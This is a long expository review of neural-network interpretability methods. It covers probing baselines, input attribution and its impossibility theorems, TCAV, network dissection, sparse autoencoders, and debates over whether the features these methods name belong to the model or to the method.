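How easy a property is to extract also depends on what is extracting it. One good reason to prefer linear probes is that a unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear probe can read a property, a single unit probably could too, though perhaps none does. Belinkov cites one study in which networks tended to make predictions consistent with a property when its description length was short, which suggests that easily extracted information is more likely to be used. But other work he reviews is evidence against this, including some on amnesic probing, in which researchers delete a decodable property and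 check whether the output changes.

Linear probes can also mislead researchers about how a network arranges a property. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) group activations with the same label into regions without training a probe. They merge these regions as long as they don't overlap regions with other labels. With 17 parts of speech, BERT's activations formed 17 regions, so straight boundaries could separate them all. Activations from RoBERTa-large, a related model, formed 1,487 regions. But a linear classifier fitted 99.97 per cent of the RoBERTa-large examples, so a few hard-to-classify words may be enough to break up the regions. Zhou and Srikumar also found that accuracy could vary by about 8 per cent between training runs of the same classifier, more than many of the differences researchers report between layers.

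### Comparing against untrained networks

If a probe's score reflects how easily information can be extracted from a network, an untrained network with random weights is a natural baseline. Several early probing studies made this comparison and, according to Belinkov, found that probes could decode a significant amount of information from random networks. A layer with random weights scrambles its input but usually leaves different words distinguishable.

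*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance successes. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a copy of BERT with random weights. A simple probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews from that copy's activations with some success.

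To run the proposed test, researchers train a probe on the real network and the same kind of probe on B copies with fresh random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If a probe on the trained network does better than the probes on all 100 random copies, the p-value is about 0.01. In the first of three experiments, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

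The third experiment tested whether the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, for place names predict latitude and longitude. The word vectors that enter the first layer accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After passing through layers with random weights, they accounted for about 38 per cent. The trained network's final layers predicted location significantly better than the random ones, but a large part of what might look like a map of the world was already in the word vectors.

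Random layers preserve much of the information in the word vectors, so the test measures what training added to it. A network can therefore fail the test and still contain the information. The sentiment result also doesn't show that training added nothing, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, although it didn't reach statistical significance.

More broadly, the paper proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify the questions the explanation must answer about the network (μ), the kinds of explanation they will consider (ℰ), and how they measure an answer's error (D). The best explanation is the member of ℰ with the lowest average error on questions drawn from μ. Researchers would also report how uncertain the estimate is and whether several incompatible explanations do equally well.

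For a linear probe, every question has the form "which label goes with this activation?", ℰ contains the linear classifiers, and D counts wrong labels. None of these questions is about what would happen if the activation changed, so even the probe that answers them best may be no evidence that the network uses the property. Another probe may also answer them equally well. For example, if the past-tense reviews in D_P all happened to be long, a probe that detected length would score as well as one that detected tense.

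*The Dead Salmons* also lists baselines for other claims. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations are related to them at all, and randomising one block of layers tests whether that block contributes anything. Rotating the activations at random should leave a linear probe's accuracy roughly unchanged, so it is a better test of claims about individual units. The proposal requires researchers to state which question they chose, but they can still choose one that favours the explanation they already like.

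### When researchers know how the data arose

Even if a probe is more accurate on a trained network than on copies with random weights, the network may not have learned about the property. Training might only have made the words easier to identify, and the probe might have learned to infer the property from them. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) separates these possibilities by using data generated by a process that is known exactly.

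In one experiment, researchers trained a language model from scratch on a million short texts about a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Each text gave the starting state, the final state and a program of six to ten actions, such as "move" and "turn right", that led from one to the other, but not the states in between. They then trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations after each action, where the robot was, which way it was facing and whether there was a rock in front of it.

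A powerful probe might manage this without much help from the model, because even if the activations only stored the list of actions, the probe could learn to follow the program itself. Jin and Rinard therefore trained a second probe on the same activations, using labels from an imaginary world in which "turn right" made the robot turn left, "turn left" made it move forward, and "move" made it turn right. If both probes worked everything out from a stored list, they should be equally accurate. If the first probe is more accurate, the difference must come from what the language model learned about the actions.

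The probes did better on the real world, but by much less than their raw accuracy might suggest. Jin and Rinard first tested states after six to ten actions, which the model had seen as final states in training. Two non-linear probes scored about 48 and 51 per cent, and subtracting their accuracy on the imaginary world left 12 and 15 points. For states after fewer than six or more than ten actions, the raw scores were higher, at about 52 and 58 per cent, but only 4 and 7 points remained, so comparing raw scores would put the two groups of states in the wrong order.

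The subtraction also weakens the case for keeping probes simple, because it controls for what the probe can do without the model. Even after the subtraction, the non-linear probes found more than the linear one.

The result depends on the choice of imaginary world. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was close to zero, because the robot usually ended up in a mirror image of its true state and the labels were too similar. They argue that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough, and that a negative result is not evidence against the model. This is reasonable for the few baselines they tried, but a researcher who tried dozens and reported the best could get a positive result by chance, as happened with the salmon.

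The method is hard to apply to ordinary language. For part of speech, researchers would need to know what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and Jin and Rinard doubt that this question has an answer. The method also tests only what a model has learned, so the difference could be positive even if the later layers ignored the robot's position.

### What a well-controlled probe supports

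Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of activations are difficult to defend, but that better controls allow relative ones. Suppose a small linear probe predicts part of speech from one of BERT's layers on new sentences. It does badly on random tags, beats a baseline that knows only the word, and beats the same kind of probe on copies of BERT with random weights. A researcher could then claim that training made part of speech in context easier to extract from that layer, at least for sentences like those in the test. This helps an engineer choose a layer for another classifier and gives researchers a place to try an intervention.

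A failed probe supports a weaker conclusion than an accurate one, because the activations may contain the property in a form that the probe can't detect. Some early studies took low accuracy to mean that the property was missing. Probes also find only the properties that somebody thought to label.

If the well-controlled probe outputs *verb* for "waltzes", the word's activation resembles those of verbs in whatever respect the probe measures. But the error might be in the probe rather than in BERT, so the researcher would still need Harding's "correct" intervention to find out whether BERT misrepresented the word as a verb.

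## What does scoring the parts of an input show?

Input attribution usually leaves out the activations between a network's input and output, while probing leaves out the output. In work on attribution, "features" often means the parts of an input, not the directions inside a network that are also called features.

### Two ways to divide up an output

The simplest score, the gradient, can miss an obvious influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

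Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Usually, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

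Shapley values come from economic work on how to share costs. Starting from the baseline, we switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credit each input with the change in output when we switch it. The credit depends on the order of switching, so the method averages over all n! orders π of the n inputs:

Shapleyᵢ(x) = (1/n!) Σ_π [F(inputs before i in π, and i, switched) − F(inputs before i in π switched)]

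Suppose F is min(x₁, x₂), the number of pairs we can make from x₁ left shoes and x₂ right shoes. We have one left shoe and three right shoes, and the baseline is no shoes.

| Order | Pairs after first switch | Pairs after second switch | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | ½ | ½ |

Integrated gradients instead gives the left shoe a score of 1 and the right shoes 0. Along the straight line the inputs are α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller and the output rises only with x₁. Both methods divide up the same total, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

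They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims, and give four other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. But anyone who thinks that both kinds of shoe deserve credit can reject the axioms.

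### Where in the input, but not as what

Suppose BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and "waltzes" gets the highest score. BERT may have treated the noun as a verb, or the classifier may fail on rare words. The score fits both explanations because the output depends on "waltzes" in either case.

More accurate scores would not remove the ambiguity. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however they compute that output. One network might sort words into nouns and verbs in a middle layer, while another might look up each sentence in a table. Their scores would be the same if their outputs always matched. This rule is sensible for dividing credit among inputs, but scores that satisfy it can't show what any internal state represents. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion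 that the method does not address the network's "logic".

Images raise the same problem. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. Räz is discussing the image regions that activate single units, but the point applies equally to regions with high attribution scores.

Scores can still be useful when the concept is unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that classified questions and found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. An engineer could see that this dependence was undesirable without knowing what concept, if any, the network associated with the word.

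### Saliency maps and random weights

Researchers call a map of pixel scores a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map after each replacement.

When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. The maps barely changed for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, or for its combination with GradCAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation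 between the new and original scores fell to about zero almost immediately when the comparison included their signs.

The outline remains because the formula multiplies the gradients by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network's weights are, so the map keeps some of the picture's shape.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of a set of shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The team compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The two looked strikingly similar, so a map can look like a good explanation just because it outlines the object.

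*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to name each one. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. The reply is persuasive about the ranking of methods, because an outline is a poor test when the picture contains only one object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) comes closer to the original result, finding that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation were sensitive to random weights.

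Researchers still use the test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to maps from a new image classifier, finds that they change greatly when the weights do, and suggests from this that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But multiplying an image by almost any of the network's weights would also produce a map that changes with them. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network, but not that it identifies the right regions.

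### What a score predicts

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many attribution methods, a positive score for an input does not show that a small increase in that input would raise the output. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. Linearity means that if a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would have got alone.

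For example, suppose two networks score loan applications by income alone. The baseline income is 0 and the applicant's is 1. In network A, the output always equals the income. In network B, the output rises to 1.5 at an income of 0.5, then falls to 1 at an income of 1. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's income, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. Yet a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B.

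Now take any rule that guesses from the score alone whether the output is rising or falling. If it answers "rising" for A with probability r, it must do so for B too. It is then right about A with probability r and about B with probability 1 − r, which is no better than a coin with a suitable bias. Linearity allows the same construction when there are other inputs. The general result is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

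Here specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all networks that behave one way near the input, and sensitivity is the lowest probability among all networks that behave the other way there.

The theorem applies when the input can vary continuously around its actual value and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. Plain gradients also give the right answer for sufficiently small changes, because they don't depend on a distant baseline.

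The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often training produces networks like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and checked the scores against the effects of changing the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were fairly small, so the experiments don't show how often the failure occurs in large ones.

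They propose changing the input many times and running the network each time. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could detect over 90 per cent of cases where an output is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The score of 1 for income is still correct as a share of the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to use it to predict the effect of small changes.

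*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are strongly correlated. Equally good models can then rely on different inputs. If income and spending carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and another a model that relies on spending. A ranking of inputs by importance will change between runs if it follows each model, and will be wrong about one of the models if it stays fixed. Leaving the two inputs unranked avoids the conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. This is a problem for someone who wants one ranking for a whole dataset, but less so for claims about what a single network represents, since two trained networks may really differ.

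### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that users often want to know whether a concept such as "glass" or "paper" mattered to a prediction, which pixel scores can't tell them. It presents a method from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, as a way to ask. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, combines a probe with a measure of the output's sensitivity. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, researchers take these steps:

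1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations f_l(x) at layer l. The concept activation vector v_C is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.
3. For each picture x of a zebra, calculate how quickly the network's zebra score s would rise if the activation moved along v_C:

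   S_C(x) = ∇s(f_l(x)) · v_C

4. Find the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive:

   TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S_C(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random pictures for comparison. Moving along a meaningless vector should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it, so they use a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

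TCAV comes closer to supporting a claim about concepts than probing or pixel scores do, because it measures whether the later layers respond to a direction that a probe can read. For example, the network that stored tense in an unused unit had the output y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂, so its gradient with respect to the hidden units is (1, 0). The direction for tense is (0, 1), so the sensitivity, which is the dot product of the two, is zero even though the probe was perfect.

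But the final score can hide this, because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose the past-tense reviews used as examples were slightly more favourable than the random ones, which tilted the vector to about (0.01, 1). The sensitivity would then be 0.01 for every review, and the TCAV score would be 1, the maximum. If the tilt recurred in every run, the result would also pass the significance test. Kim and colleagues mention that the score could use the size of the sensitivities instead, which would reveal the problem here.

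A vector may also represent something other than its label. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector learned from pictures of CEOs. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. They suggest using such results to find biases in the example pictures. Repeating the runs would not reveal this bias, because only the random pictures change between runs. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, also tend to have overlapping vectors. Kim and colleagues handle this by training the classifier to separate one concept from the other, which gives a relative score.

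Räz argues that the difficulty is partly one of principle, because a limited set of examples never settles a concept's meaning. Adding more varied examples, such as pictures of CEOs in jumpers, helps, and TCAV lets researchers add as many as they like. But TCAV finds only what a linear classifier can detect. He recommends combining it with methods that have different weaknesses, such as constructing images that strongly activate part of the network. Agreement between the methods would raise our confidence that the network represents the concept, but wouldn't confirm it.

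In Harding's terms, TCAV gives evidence of information and some evidence of use. Her ablation test also checks that other properties stay the same, but a step along the "striped" direction may change what the activation indicates about grass or legs. TCAV doesn't test for error, so it cannot show that a network misrepresented a plain horse as striped.

### Useful approximations

Attribution and TCAV are both post-hoc methods, which researchers apply to a trained network that wasn't designed to be easy to understand. Cynthia Rudin and other critics object that such explanations only approximate what the network does. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that scientists routinely learn from simplified models that are not strictly true. Oh distinguishes understanding a network from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on, and argues that an approximate explanation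 can help with the phenomenon if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests, a standard he calls "bounded factivity".

His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who applied attribution and other methods to networks trained on images of human pancreas tissue. The best network relied less on the insulin-producing beta cells than researchers would have expected, and more on other hormone-producing cells and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances in the tissue, controlled for age, sex and body mass index, and found that islets in diabetic patients were significantly closer to fat cells.

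This is a good defence of attribution as a source of hypotheses. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not undermine it, because the evidence for the finding is the measured distances, not the scores. For the same reason, the finding does not support any claim about what the network represents. It would still be true if the network had responded to pale round patches and had no state that represented a fat cell.

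Oh acknowledges that his argument rests mainly on one case study, excludes generative models, and gives no measurable criteria for when an approximation is good enough. Such criteria matter more when researchers study the network itself, because they have no tissue to measure and must check the explanation against the network's own computations.

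## Do named features belong to the model or to the method?

Probing and TCAV both start from a concept that researchers have chosen. Researchers can also start from the parts of a network and look for a concept that fits each one. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using a method they called network dissection. They collected images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps or grass. To label a unit, they took these steps:

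1. Run the network on all the images and find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of locations.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the activation exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that these regions share with the concept's marked regions by the total area that either covers.
4. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, as long as its score is above 0.04.

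If the unit's regions cover 300 pixels, the lamps cover 200 and the two share 100, the score for *lamp* is 100/400, or 0.25.

A score of 0.04 is a weak match, and the label can only come from the list. A unit that responded to any bright round object might count as a lamp detector because nobody had marked bright round objects. But the matches also depend on the network. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activation space, which replaced each unit with a mixture of units but kept all the information, far fewer of the mixtures matched a concept. If the matches had come only from the images and the list, the rotation should have made no difference.

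Since many single units have no one clear meaning, researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better candidates.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network has more meaningful directions than dimensions. A small example shows why this makes the directions hard to recover. Suppose an activation space has two dimensions and three directions, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, at 120 degrees to one another, which add up to zero. If the first two concepts are present with strength 1, the activation is φ₁ + φ₂. But 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ + φ₃ gives the same activation, so we can't tell from the activation whether the third concept is present.

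A sparse autoencoder settles such cases by assuming that few concepts are present at once. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from a learned list of directions d₁ to d_m, plus a constant b:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of this loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

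The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which has weight λ and grows with the size of the entries in z. In the two-dimensional case, both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity term is 2λ for φ₁ + φ₂ and 5λ for the alternative. The loss therefore favours the first description, and this preference comes from the method, not from the activation.

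Researchers also have to choose how to limit the entries in z. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that doubling a direction's length and halving its entry in z would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. One way to prevent this is to fix the length of every direction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries instead. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch, with an average of k per input.

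Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so features get their labels after training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure in which a language model reads up to 15 of the texts that most activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate model then receives the description and 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The share it gets right is the feature's interpretability score.

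In early work, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. Anthropic later trained an autoencoder with 34 million directions on one of its Claude models, and the company's researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

### Six directions or nine

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that longer lists of features would bring researchers closer to understanding how a network works. His example in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) is a model that represents circles, triangles and squares, each of which can be red, blue or green. If the model represents colour and shape separately, it needs six directions. But an autoencoder with room for more might learn nine, one for each combination, such as *red circle*.

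The loss can be lower for the nine combinations than for the six directions. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation for a red circle is r + c. An autoencoder that has learned the six directions represents this activation with two entries of 1, so the sparsity term is 2λ. An autoencoder that has learned the nine combinations has a direction of length 1 halfway between r and c. It needs only one entry, of √2, so the term is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the second autoencoder has the lower loss even though its directions don't match the model's.

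The difference matters for inputs that were missing from the autoencoder's training data. If that data contained no green triangles, an autoencoder with separate directions for colours and shapes could still describe a green triangle, but one with a direction for each combination would have no direction for it. To find out which description fits the model, researchers would need to check whether its later layers respond to green in the same way whatever the shape.

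*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* describes a similar case, with red and blue eggs and cubes. As the autoencoder grows, it might go from two features for properties, to four for kinds of object, to one for each of the twenty images in the data. But the essay defends the longer lists of features for some purposes. If a network behaves the same way on all red eggs and differently on blue cubes, engineers can test it one kind at a time instead of image by image, much as programmers test software. This is a good reason to use the lists to organise tests, but it doesn't make *red egg* a variable in the network's own computation.

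### What the strong feature hypothesis claims

Smith distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority do. Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption. The strong feature hypothesis adds this assumption to the strong version. If it is true, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe a network, and engineers could check the network for safety by reading through the list.

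Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak version, but he thinks finding many directions with clear meanings does little to support the strong one. He also gives reasons to doubt that every direction has a meaning of its own. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, even though the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network had such a counter, researchers could not tell what it was for from the texts that activate it.

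Labels can also be wrong about directions that do have a role in language. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found features that seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. When he looked at the texts that activated these features most strongly, many of the features appeared to be about something more specific. The usual labelling procedure starts from such texts, so it would have missed what the features did in the sentences he was studying.

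### Knowledge without a state that stands for it

Smith's most general argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that a system is disposed to act in the right way although no part of it represents the rule or fact. Dennett was attacking the view behind the slogan "no computation without representation". On this view, a system that knows something must have an internal state that stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price.

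Chess shows why some knowledge has to be like this. An internal picture of the board doesn't fully explain how a player finds a legal move, because she must then find a legal move on the picture, which is nearly the same problem. If she consults an internal statement of how knights move, she still needs some way of applying it, and at some point she must move correctly without consulting anything.

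Smith applies this to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero might prefer move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions after A. Some state presumably registers that it chose A, but the reasons for the choice may be spread over the whole search, with no state that represents them. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model, and uses AlphaZero only to show that a machine can have tacit knowledge.

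The findings about Othello-GPT fit this picture well. If it does choose moves through thousands of separate rules, its knowledge of the board is explicit while much of its knowledge of the game is tacit. The argument shows that researchers can't conclude that a network lacks knowledge just because a feature for it is missing, though it doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

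In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that any existing experiment could show whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people cannot understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but does not fit the model of separate directions would count against the hypothesis, and he pointed to work on features that need more than one dimension. In the best-known example, a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. He also conceded that "some or many" was a bit of a leap from the uncontroversial claim that networks represent at least some things as directions.

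Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and titled the post "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He now thinks that a regress always ruled out versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is convincing against anyone who treats the labelled feature as the whole explanation. It is less convincing against someone who says that the feature gets its meaning from how later layers use it, since nothing then has to understand the feature. Smith himself says that functions give representations their meaning, so his objection still allows for features with well-tested functions.

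### Recovering directions that researchers already know

The strong hypothesis implies that there is a correct list of features for an autoencoder to find. Nobody has that list for a language model, but researchers can make artificial activations from a list they choose.

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each one the correct number of directions and the correct average number of active entries. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity to any learned direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are the same.

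When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which researchers might well have taken as a success. When some directions were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, each of the four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

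Smith had written that he knew of no evidence, even in artificial settings, that autoencoders converge on the true features. TopK's near-perfect score is such evidence, but it depended on information that researchers don't have about a real network. In another artificial experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues review, TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of 128 known directions when it kept 20 entries for each input, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. A method designed to adapt to each feature's frequency recovered 100 per cent with the right assumptions about frequency and 3.9 per cent with the wrong ones.

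In both experiments, the activations really were sums of separate directions, and in Korznikov and colleagues' data the directions also occurred independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder, because concepts in real text are correlated.

### Random parts and random networks

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an autoencoder's scores depend on what it has learned. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For comparison, they trained some with the decoder's directions frozen at their random starting values, and others with the encoder's weights frozen at theirs. When the encoder's weights are frozen, training can change only the thresholds and the decoder, so which inputs activate each feature is largely fixed.

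| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy in predicting a concept from one entry | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success in editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The reconstruction figures come from a design called JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry, and the others come from BatchTopK. On concept prediction, where guessing would score 0.50, an autoencoder with random directions did as well as a fully trained one, so this test provides little evidence that the learned directions are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. But the encoder can still learn when to activate each random direction, so chance may not fully explain the result.

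The claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders relies mostly on a milder restriction, which let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at or above 0.8. These autoencoders reconstructed 79 per cent of the variance and scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They sometimes did better than the fully trained ones at editing facts.

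This baseline is less random than it seems. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any perpendicular direction of length 1. Its similarity to u is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so training could still move a direction a long way towards something meaningful. The completely frozen versions are stricter, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7. The results are good evidence that high scores do not validate a feature, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, but they do not show that training contributes nothing.

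Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word vectors that enter the first layer, while others had random ones. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred.

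A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, and each description was scored on how well it predicted where its feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. Some of the features must therefore be easy to label for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

A likely reason is that random layers leave different words distinguishable, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for a single word, and a label such as "the word *dog*" is easy to write and to test. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones.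 It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way.

This suggests that the later layers of a trained network contain features that random networks lack, and that the interpretability score doesn't capture the difference. However, higher entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, because a feature could also respond to many unrelated tokens, and the control had high entropy throughout.

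### Different runs, split features and shared labels

If features belong to the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 and found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features between runs. Xiangchen Song and colleagues have since argued that better design choices can make autoencoders much more consistent, and reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different TopK runs. The two figures measure different things, since an average can be high even if many pairs match only roughly.

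A feature that appears in one run but not another might still be real, because each autoencoder can learn only some of the features. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a feature is real either. Two autoencoders trained on coloured shapes could both learn the nine combinations because the same loss favours them in both runs.

The size of the dictionary also changes what the features are. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as *dog* might become *greyhound*, *poodle* and so on. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first had learned, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts for *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*. If a feature can be divided in this way, it is hard to argue that it was a basic unit of the network. Smith points to the limiting case, noted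 earlier by researchers at OpenAI, in which a large enough dictionary has a separate direction for every input.

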